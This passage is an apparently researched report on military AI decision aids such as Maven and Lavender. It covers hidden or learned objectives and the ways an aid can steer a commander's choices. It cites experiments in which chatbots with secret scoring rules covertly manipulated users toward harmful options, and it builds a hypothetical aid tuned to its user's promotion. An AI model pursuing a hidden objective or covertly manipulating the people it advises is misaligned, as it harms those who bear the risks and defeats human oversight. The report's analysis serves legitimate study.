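# Military decision aids with objectives of their own: influence on commanders, hidden goals and oversight

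## What is a military decision aid, and what does it mean for one to have its own objective?

A military decision aid is software that gives a person information, rankings or recommendations for a decision that the person formally makes. An analyst uses one to find vehicles in drone video, a logistics officer to compare supply routes, and a general to choose between plans. Military writers often call these tools decision-support systems (DSS). They differ from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human input at the time, because a person formally makes the decision.

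Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, specialists built the early ones by hand as elaborate decision trees, and developers have since moved towards training them on large amounts of data. This can make it harder to find out what goal an aid's advice serves. A reviewer can read a rule that a programmer wrote, but a tendency learned in training may not be written down anywhere, so the reviewer has to infer it from the system's behaviour or internals.

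Suppose an aid's advice is aimed at something other than the mission. The operator (anyone who uses the aid in service, from an analyst to a commander) still decides, but chooses from a list of options that serves that other aim. An aid tuned to get its own user promoted is a useful test case because the motive is ordinary.

### From sensor data to a commander's choice

The American colonel John Boyd described military decision-making as a loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Wood and colleagues place decision aids in the first three phases.

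The first step is detection, in which an image-recognition model goes through drone or satellite pictures and scores each thing that might be a vehicle, a launcher or a person. Whatever scores above a threshold appears on the analyst's screen. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, started with this job in 2017, when analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the department's chief AI officer. Somebody has to set the threshold, and lowering it finds more launchers but also flags more tractors by mistake.

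A detection becomes a nomination when the software recommends the object as a target. A widely reported example is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces use to score people. Wood and colleagues, relying mainly on reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, write that Lavender turns patterns of calls and messages, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score, and flags the highest scorers for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, covers buildings, tunnels and other structures. Israel says a human operator must always approve lethal or destructive action.

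Ranking puts the nominations in order, and that order affects which ones people examine. If a list holds three hundred nominations and a targeting cell has time to examine only thirty in a shift, the cell will in effect never consider the one ranked 200th.

Decision aids also draft courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for a commander to choose from. The software works through combinations of units, routes, timings and fuel, drops those that break a constraint, and presents a handful of the rest. With large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, operators can also ask which option carries the least risk or how the enemy might respond. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, are uneasy about demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, generates plans and sends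 commands to a remote vehicle. Testers cannot validate a tool whose tasks have no clear boundary, and the conversational interface encourages operators to think of it as a companion.

The output gets harder to check as it moves along this path. Someone can often establish eventually whether the object under the trees was a launcher, but not which plan for taking a town was best, because the force carries out only one plan and the enemy reacts to it. Probasco and colleagues note that weather forecasts are reliable only a week or so ahead, even with good instruments and well-understood physics, whereas few tactical or operational models outside the physics-based ones have ever been adequately validated. Where there are no known right answers, a developer training an aid has to choose something measurable to stand in for a good decision, and that choice is one way the aid can acquire an objective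 other than the mission.

### What is in service at the end of 2026

The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The US government owns it and Palantir develops it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts, and processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Stanley put the number of users at over 50,000 in May 2026, and by September a Pentagon official put it at more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). An agreement of 1 October opened Maven to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves.

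Officials credit Maven with a large part in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. Terrill reports that Defense Department officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. By mid-May, Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets. These figures measure volume and speed, but not how many of the targets were the right ones, which is much harder to count.

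GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August the department announced that ChatGPT and Grok would join Google's Gemini there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The eligible workforce is 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). ChatGPT is approved for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), so much of its use is presumably paperwork.

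But the portal also hosts agents, which Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) defines as programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as running a scheduled search. Stanley counted over 60,000 of them in May, including some that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict and are therefore decision aids. Small teams can build agents close to the people who will use them. One team worked in a tent at Fort Campbell with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. When agents are developed this way, many different people decide what an aid should be good at.

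The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. The Department of War's official release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, and that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the network is also meant to recommend courses of action, and that its first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes a plan to embed such agents in command systems like Maven. It is unclear how much of this commanders already use. The CDAO, the Pentagon office that leads the project, lists it under "development and experimentation", which suggests it is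 not yet a finished product.

Other countries have their own systems or are buying Maven, the American one. Ukraine's Delta gives its forces a shared picture of the battlefield and has sped up artillery targeting, according to Rondeaux's *The Algorithmic Fog of War*. Ukraine's forces also use Maven, partly to help intercept Russian attack drones, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence*. Russia is reportedly fielding a system called Svod, which Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes as an attempt to merge drone, sensor and reconnaissance data for commanders and forward units. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that Poland agreed late in 2026 to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, under the name Saturn, with access for every service branch. Germany has declined to buMaven for now and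 plans to deploy its own system from 2027, according to CNA's *Germany's Helsing to unveil AI-based military software as a rival to Palantir*.

### The Nellis planning trial

The more interesting public evidence is about the quality of the plans, because speed is easy to show. In 2025, an AI system and human planners both built courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, the software took less than a minute and its solutions were rated 97 percent viable and tactically valid, while the humans took roughly 19 minutes and theirs were rated 48 percent.

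The article cautions that the software's vendor had prepared the problem beforehand by normalising the data, cleaning up the spreadsheets and translating narrative material into a form the program could use. It also cautions that the exercise was a two-week sprint, far from deployment in a working headquarters. One of the operators called the machine's output an "80 percent solution", a starting point that experienced planners still had to finish.

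"Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the forces on hand, which is a test of feasibility. Under American joint doctrine, a course of action should also be adequate to the mission and acceptable in its costs and risks, among other things. A plan to sit still and guard the fuel would be feasible even if it did nothing to accomplish the mission. According to the article, experienced operators caught hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the machine's options unworkable. That is hard to reconcile with the 97 percent figure unless those options were in the remaining 3 percent or the rating left out things the operators knew.

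The trial is fair evidence that software can produce many feasible plans quickly from clean data. It doesn't show which of those plans the software would rank first, or why. If six plans satisfy every constraint, ranking them requires some further preference, and software with almost any preference could score 97 percent on viability.

### Five meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" has several meanings that are easily confused. An invented example is an aid that picks roads for supply convoys to an outpost. One road runs through a valley with good radio coverage, and the other crosses a mountain with poor coverage. The enemy attacks convoys 4 times in every 100 runs through the valley and 8 times in every 100 runs over the mountain. The log includes only attacks that crews radio in as they happen, so it contains all 4 valley attacks but only 2 of the 8 mountain attacks.

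- The *stated purpose* is what the army bought the aid for, which is to get supplies through with as few attacks as possible.
- The *proxy metric* is the measurable quantity that stands in for the purpose. Here it is the number of attacks in the log.
- The *training objective* is the quantity that training increases by adjusting the system. Say the engineers deduct one point for each logged attack. Over 100 runs the valley road then scores −4 and the mountain road −2, and training pushes the aid towards the road that is twice as dangerous.
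- The *learned objective* is what the trained aid in fact tends to bring about. In this case it might be convoys on high ground. If the army later puts radio relays on the mountain, all 8 attacks reach the log and the engineers' own formula now favours the valley, yet an aid that nobody retrains may go on recommending the mountain.
- A *hidden objective* is an aim that shapes the output while the people who rely on the aid do not know of it. The drift towards high ground is hidden if no one has noticed it. So is a small bonus that a contractor slips into the score for every convoy that passes the contractor's own roadside sensors.

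An aid's objective is "hidden" if the people using the aid don't know about it, whether it arose by accident in training or someone put it there to deceive them. A truck driver relying on the aid may be unable to tell which of these happened.

An aid has an objective if its output consistently tends towards some result, and keeps doing so when circumstances change. This doesn't require the software to be conscious or want anything. If an aid recommends a mountain road, and switches to a different high road when engineers close the first, that is evidence of an objective. A detector that misses trucks under trees also errs consistently, but its errors don't change with circumstances in a way that produces the same result. The line between a bias and an objective is blurry, and a crew under fire has little reason to care which one their aid has.

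Wood and colleagues adopt a definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi in which an AI system generates its outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition fits the stated purpose and the training objective well enough, but it fits the learned objective badly because no human defined "convoys on high ground" as a goal.

### A priority that the users cannot see

Liptak's short story *Deficiency Agent*, from January 2026, shows what this might look like to an operator. In the story, Marines escort robotic supply trucks on directions from a navigation aid called TION. One morning TION assigns a long, roundabout route. Parker, the specialist whose job is to notice when the system behaves oddly, asks why and gets no useful reason. He guesses that TION chose the route to collect new camera footage. The lieutenant, who was trained to trust such systems, accepts the route.

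Militants then fake a traffic jam with a wagonload of old mobile phones so that TION will divert the trucks into a side street, where they ambush the convoy. One Marine is badly wounded. The survivors escape along a road that is also a quicker way to their destination, but TION directs them back towards the original route. Parker traces that route on the map and sees that it bends towards an unexplained equipment marker for no tactical reason. The marker represents a sensor tower with a jammed wiper and a dusty lens. After he clears the lens, TION allows the convoy to continue its delivery.

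The militants meant to deceive the Marines, but nobody meant the detour to the tower as a trick. Someone had made the tower a top priority, and secrecy rules kept its purpose from the people on the road. The software weighed a cleaning job against a supply run on a scale they could not inspect. For all the reader learns, the priority may have been sensible, but it was still a hidden objective for the people who bore the risk.

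Parker's first guess at the aid's objective, based on a single odd recommendation, was wrong. He got closer only after the ambush had forced the convoy off its path and the aid's directions still led back to the same place. This was the test of persistence under changed circumstances, and Parker took a casualty in the course of it.

The story is not evidence that real aids behave this way. In an essay on it, Rondeaux argues that the dirty-lens problem "is already here", and cites the difficulty Ukrainian commanders face when Delta and a second targeting program, Kropyva, give conflicting recommendations without reasons. Her opening scene of such a conflict is imagined. She makes a reasonable case that operators can be unable to see why an aid ranks one target above another, but she does not document a fielded aid pursuing a priority that its users did not know about. Opacity makes a hidden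 objective possible and harder to spot, but it does not establish that one exists.

### The promotion case

Understanding an aid tuned to promotion requires knowing how officers are promoted. In the US forces, and with variations in many others, an officer's immediate superior, the rater, writes a regular evaluation report, commonly once a year or when one of them changes jobs. A more senior officer often adds a comparison with others of the same rank. A selection board, a panel of officers who may never have worked with the candidate, then reads the accumulated file and chooses people for promotion or command. An officer needs a minimum time in grade before a board will consider the file, typically holds a given command for only about two years, and may have to leave the service after being passed over repeatedly. Events recorded during the officer's own tour count most, while consequences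 that appear five years later tend to be recorded in someone else's file.

The central hypothetical is a battalion commander's planning aid whose advice tends to raise the commander's chances of promotion. Its stated purpose is still to produce better plans. The proxy metric might be the marks in evaluation reports, and the training objective might be a score that engineers compute from those marks. The learned objective would be whatever pattern of advice was associated with high scores. The commander may or may not know about this objective. Even if the commander does, it can still be hidden from the superiors who rely on the plans and the soldiers who carry them out.

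Unlike with the convoy aid, the operator here gains from the distortion. A commander whose plans keep winning praise has much less reason to complain than a convoy crew that discovers its aid drifts towards dangerous roads.

An aid tuned to advance careers does not necessarily do harm. If raters and boards judged perfectly, advice that helped a career would also help the mission, and the tuning would hardly matter. The harm depends on how much the decisions that look good on a personnel record differ from good decisions, and on whether the operator follows the advice. People sometimes follow a machine's advice too readily (automation bias) and sometimes reject advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

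No known public record shows an armed force using a decision aid tuned to get its user promoted. The ingredients exist separately: software that drafts and ranks plans, careers that depend on written evaluations, and training methods that increase a measurable stand-in for what people want. The idea that they could be combined in one aid is an inference. Official accounts of the American systems describe their purpose as faster and better-informed decisions, but neither Stanley's testimony nor the Department of War's release on Agent Network states what quantity the training of any component increases. The lack of any mention of promotion in these accounts is therefore no evidence that such an aid exists, and only weak evidence against it.

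## How far can an aid steer a decision that a human formally makes?

How readily operators follow an aid depends partly on automation bias and algorithm aversion, and either can get people killed. An operator with automation bias might approve a strike on a tractor because the screen labels it a launcher. As an example of algorithm aversion, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and followed their own wrong judgement.

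In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that legal and ethical writers often assume, without testing it, that automation bias is the main danger of military AI. In the few experiments on people with military training, participants mostly resisted bad machine advice, which gives his objection some support. But in the clearest of those experiments the advice was either right or wrong, and an aid tuned to promotion would seldom need to recommend anything plainly wrong.

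### Seven routes of influence

An aid can influence a choice without giving an order or stating anything false.

- *The options shown.* An aid drafts three plans for taking a bridge, all of them assaults, and the commander never considers a blockade.
- *Their order.* An aid lists the northernmost of three river crossings first, and the staff spends most of the morning on it.
- *The default.* A strike form arrives with the aircraft and the bomb already filled in, so approval takes one click and any change takes twenty minutes.
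- *The wording of gains and losses.* An aid describes a raid as one from which 90 percent of the company returns unhurt, rather than one that kills or wounds 10 percent of it.
- *The confidence displayed.* An aid marks a house as an enemy headquarters with "94 percent confidence", and the watch officer doesn't ask for a second drone pass.
- *What is left out.* An estimate of civilian harm counts the people who live in a building but not the patients in the clinic on its ground floor.
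- *The time allowed.* A countdown gives the operator ninety seconds before a target is expected to move.

These examples are hypothetical, but armed forces use software of these kinds. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, discusses programs that recognise targets, model the effects of weapons and estimate civilian harm. It insists that a person must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. But that person will often start from the program's estimate, so an aid that undercounts the clinic influences a judgement that the law reserves for a human.

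The routes also reinforce one another. A targeting cell that examines thirty of its three hundred nominations in an eight-hour shift can give each 16 minutes. If the commander tells the cell to examine all three hundred, each gets 96 seconds, too little time to open the source video, so its members rely on the confidence figure. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, by Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, argues that time pressure, cognitive limits and opaque software can together leave a person with little influence over a decision that formally remains theirs.

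An aid can steer a campaign without distorting any single decision in it. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have often held back simply because they could not find more targets. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies one hundred legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day, or more than 18,000 a year. A commander could examine each target carefully, approve only lawful strikes, and still wage a far more destructive war than with a shorter list. Shereshevsky presents this argument as theoretical and notes that nobody yet knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such systems.

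### Wrong advice that people can check

Kahn and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether future officers follow bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy, using wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured.

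In most rounds, the cadet gave a first answer, received a recommendation that the researchers described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all 25 or younger and with some university education.

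The easier rounds are the useful ones, because a careful person could check the aircraft against the guide. In those rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both figures include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores.

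The cadets' training may explain this. They knew more about AI than the public sample did, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right against the public's 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. People who can recognise the aircraft have less need of advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training is the cause.

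Knowing more about AI does not always reduce automation bias. In an earlier survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that this bias followed something like the Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make operators worse at using it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. They write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their count of 516 trials for the cadets is almost exactly the 519 that the design would produce without that filter (44 percent of the 2,360 tasks came with AI advice, and half of those were easy). Without the filter, a cadet who answered correctly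 and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

The effect of displayed confidence is more worrying. Some recommendations came with a statement that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others with a statement that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with the first statement and 4.6 percent with the second. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to these statements as a sign of good judgement. In service it might be one, since a well-tested system deserves more trust, but in the experiment the statements had no connection with whether the advice was right. In real life,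 the vendor or headquarters that supplies an aid is likely to write the statement about its testing.

A good record can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An aid with a misplaced priority could have an excellent record on everything its users can check.

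Trainee officers in Australia paid even less attention to a machine. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports a 2024 experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in which 81 trainees played gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds on a screen, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. The trainee could shoot or let the clip run out. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

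The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees chose correctly. But in one set of clips, the trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly about a stranger carrying a camera than about one carrying a rifle.

This is weaker evidence of immunity to the labels than it seems. The researchers had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and the trainees could see the stranger for themselves. With 81 people, the estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. In one set of clips, the estimated effect of a correct label over an incorrect one was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.39. In the same clips, the estimated effect of the stranger's gender was 0.55, which the researchers counted as significant.

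Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer direct perception to second-hand information, especially when much is at stake. That is plausible for a gunner with a camera feed, but a commander choosing between two river crossings cannot observe the outcomes directly, because neither crossing has happened yet.

### Distrust of machine-nominated strikes

The largest of the military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, ran it with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross, also of Haifa. They built a close replica of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

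Participants decided whether to approve strikes, some using information from the aid and others using information from human intelligence officers. Those informed by the officers were more willing to approve, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, and adds that this is "a single study with clear limitations".

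Such a comparison does not measure how carefully people examine a target before approving it. Suppose that 80 percent of people approve a strike when human officers nominate the target and 70 percent approve when the aid does. That would be algorithm aversion, but any number of the 70 percent might have approved the aid's target without examining it. Some of them might approve human nominations just as readily, which would be a serious problem but not one specific to AI.

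According to the abstract, explanatory features led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Those features also reduced the extra caution that people had shown towards the machine. Whether less caution is desirable depends on what the explanation contains, which the aid's designers choose. An explanation can list three true facts in favour of a strike and omit a fourth that counts against it. Kahn and colleagues also point to research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI.

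### Advice about whose lives to risk

Choosing a plan often means weighing one good against another, such as the safety of soldiers against that of civilians. Advice can change how people weigh them without adding any facts. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a test with 62 US military cadets, who spent three months of a strategy course working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person in the same role for the other 21. Both helped the cadets gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats.

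Afterwards each cadet faced a war dilemma with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians and none of the soldiers to the reverse, with three compromises in between. The cadets chose first on their own, again after written advice from their adviser to minimise total deaths, and a third time after advice to minimise civilian deaths even if more soldiers died.

Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice after the first piece of advice. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, with 20 of 41 cadets changing their choice after the robot's advice and 10 of 21 after the human's. When the advice reversed, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice and 14 with a different one.

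Half the cadets changed their minds about who should die, which is alarming, but the advice may not explain all of the changes. No group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from repetition. Asking the same question again straight after giving advice also suggests that a new answer would be welcome. The sample was small, with 62 people in total and only 21 in the human group.

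In contrast to the Israeli result, the robot and the human influenced these cadets equally, and the cadets showed no sign of trusting the machine less. This may be because they had worked with it for three months, whereas the Israeli participants presumably had no such history with the replica. If familiarity does reduce aversion, short experiments such as the West Point survey, which typically took twelve minutes, will overstate how sceptical an experienced operator is. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differed in many other ways.

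The second shift is more encouraging because it suggests that opposing advice can undo much of an adviser's influence. The researchers recommend that designers show competing values together, but an aid with a hidden objective would give its user only one side.

### Advisers with a covert aim

None of these advisers had a concealed aim, but Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) built some that did for *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their study is the closest test of the promotion case, although the 233 participants were civilians dealing with everyday problems, either purchases or emotional difficulties such as a quarrel with a friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. For a fitness tracker, the harmful options were a probable scam, a model over the user's budget, and a cheap one with a subscription that would eventually cost more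 than the user could afford.

Participants rated the options, talked with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One version was told to serve the user. Another had a secret scoring rule in its instructions: 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and nothing for the good one. The last version had the same rule and a list of manipulation tactics drawn from psychology.

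People deciding on purchases shifted to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases with the secretly scored chatbot and 28.3 percent with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 percent, so the exact gap is uncertain.) For decisions about emotional problems, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 percent. Adding the catalogue of tactics made no significant difference to these shifts; an instruction to pursue the wrong outcome was enough.

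In the purchase scenarios, 87 percent of participants found the secretly scored chatbot helpful, compared with 98 percent for the neutral one. Only 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. That rose to 29 percent when the chatbot also had the catalogue of tactics, so the tactics seem to have made people more suspicious without persuading more of them. The researchers had not asked about motives, though, so some people may have had doubts they didn't write down.

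The choices were hypothetical and the products had no brand names, so participants had little at stake and little prior knowledge to rely on. The chatbots also had a profile of each participant's personality. A battalion commander knows far more about moving companies across a river than these participants knew about unnamed fitness trackers, and would presumably be harder to push towards a bad plan. The chatbots' scoring rule was written in their instructions, and nobody had trained them to manipulate, whereas other systems have learned to influence users through training.

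In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the same general idea with more people and real choices, though not as a direct replication. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, which they would receive afterwards. A random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they could identify the promoted ones. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero for identification.

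| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

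By chance alone, 20 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book. When the chatbot hid its persuasion, the rate fell from 61 to 41 percent, but that was still nearly twice the rate for the search page, and only about 15 percent of the covert chatbot's users reported any bias. Disclosure lowered the rate from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. The five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had similar effects.

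Putting sponsored books near the top of a search page barely changed what readers chose, which is evidence against the idea that controlling a ranking means controlling the choice. But those readers knew their own tastes and could browse for as long as they liked. A targeting cell that has time to review only the first 30 of 300 nominations never sees the rest. Order probably matters most when it determines which options people never reach. For a commander comparing three plans, a conversational aid that argues for one of them is a greater danger than the order in which they are listed.

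The sponsored books in this experiment were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others. A reader who accepted one lost little and had little reason to feel cheated. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people in the persuasion groups who preferred their book to a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. A commander steered towards one of several sound plans would be in a similar position.

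### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

The military experiments are hard to reconcile with the best-known reports from an actual war. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) recounts an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call of Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people as possible targets. According to such reports, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign, and many operators trusted it so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. *Black Box Warfare* repeats both figures, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post. The Israeli military has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack.

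Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide, including the 20-second figure, were probably wrong. They write that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted under their rules of engagement. If they are right, the most important choice was the level of confidence, which senior people set once for thousands of cases. No public log of approval times exists to settle the dispute.

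If the reports are right, members of the same armed forces were wary of a targeting aid in an experiment but used one hastily in a war. This difference could have several explanations.

Workload is an obvious difference between experiments and campaigns. A participant in an experiment considers a few strikes, while an operator in a campaign may face hundreds. But workload alone does not force anyone to spend only 20 seconds on a name. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. Checking them for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or about 37 people working twelve-hour shifts every day for six weeks, and an army at war can find that many people. If its operators spent 20 seconds on a name, someone had either decided how much checking each name should get or failed to decide.

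The stakes also differ, because participants in an experiment can't kill anyone by approving the wrong strike or lose a comrade by refusing the right one. People may be cautious with machines when the main risk is killing civilians, and less so when they believe that hesitation will get their own side killed. Anger may also have played a part. According to another reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare*, also in the comments, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Such feelings were presumably stronger in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023 than among people taking a survey.

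One of Schneier's readers suggests that participants in an experiment may also be more careful because they know researchers are recording their answers. An operator late in a long shift, however, may expect nobody to review a particular approval unless something goes badly wrong.

Orders and procedures can also lead people to approve an aid's recommendations. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines how speed, cognitive bias and system error can distort oversight. If standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues place the fault with the organisation rather than the individual's psychology. An operator who has been told to clear the queue by morning may approve a name in 20 seconds despite having a low opinion of the software. Experiments on individuals at separate screens cannot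 detect this, and Kahn and colleagues propose experiments on teams instead.

Workload and orders seem the more likely explanations, because either could lead even people who distrust machines to approve recommendations quickly. They would also reconcile the two sets of evidence. The Israeli experiment compared people's willingness to approve strikes recommended by different sources, and an armed force could be warier of its software than of its analysts while still rushing through recommendations from both.

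### Close calls and missing options

On average, people with military training seldom follow bad machine advice they can check, and in strike decisions they may be warier of an aid than of a human analyst. These averages come mostly from students and simulated decisions. None of the experiments followed serving commanders through months of real work with a planning aid.

Even a perfectly measured average would not show whether an operator would notice a biased ranking. Suppose a battalion commander makes 100 planning decisions during a tour. In 80 of them, one plan is clearly best, and the aid recommends it. In the other 20, two plans are about equally good for the mission, but one would look better on an evaluation report, and the aid always ranks that one first. Without the aid, the commander would pick the better-looking plan in 10 of those 20.

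Now suppose the commander is fairly sceptical and ignores the aid in half of the 20 close calls. The commander chooses the better-looking plan in 5 of those 10 calls and in all 10 of the others. The number of close calls in which that plan is chosen rises from 10 to 15, so the aid has changed 5 decisions in 100.

By the West Point measure, this commander shows no automation bias, because the aid never recommended a worse plan. A colleague would see an aid that was right in all 80 clear cases and a commander who overruled it in 5 of the other 20, which looks like healthy independence. Even an inspector who knew exactly which plans to count would struggle to prove anything from one tour. A fair coin comes up heads at least 15 times in 20 about 2 percent of the time, so about one in fifty commanders without a tilted aid would show the same pattern by luck.

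The harm in this example is small because the plans were chosen to be equally good. If the aid also favours plans that are slightly worse for the mission, each decision does a little more harm and is a little easier to question. It is unknown how much worse the plans could get before a commander objected. The experiments with covert advisers suggest that a commander could be steered towards somewhat worse plans, but their participants had nothing to gain from the adviser's aim. A commander would have something to gain, and so might find the aid's reasons more convincing.

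Distrusting the aid also does little to protect a commander from its leaving out a good option. A commander who dislikes the aid's first plan and picks its third is still choosing from the aid's list. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. None of the other experiments removed a good option from the list to test whether anyone would notice.

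## How could promotion become the thing an aid optimises?

Armies tied officers' careers to numbers long before they had AI. In the Vietnam War the US Army counted enemy dead, and many officers believed that a high count would help their careers. The body count is a useful precedent for the promotion case because it changed how units fought as well as what they reported.

### The body count in Vietnam

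American strategy in Vietnam depended on attrition. An article in War on the Rocks describes the goal as a "crossover point", at which American forces would kill, capture or deter soldiers faster than North Vietnam could recruit, train and send them south. Holding ground meant little, so the number of enemy dead became a proxy for progress.

Guernica's *Anything That Moves* describes how pressure for high body counts passed from the Pentagon down the chain of command to patrols in the countryside. It quotes the sociologist James William Gibson, who wrote that a high body count "was crucial for promotion in the officer corps" and that many senior officers set production quotas for their units. The obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) reports that Kinnard, who served two tours in Vietnam, once overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the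 Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't."

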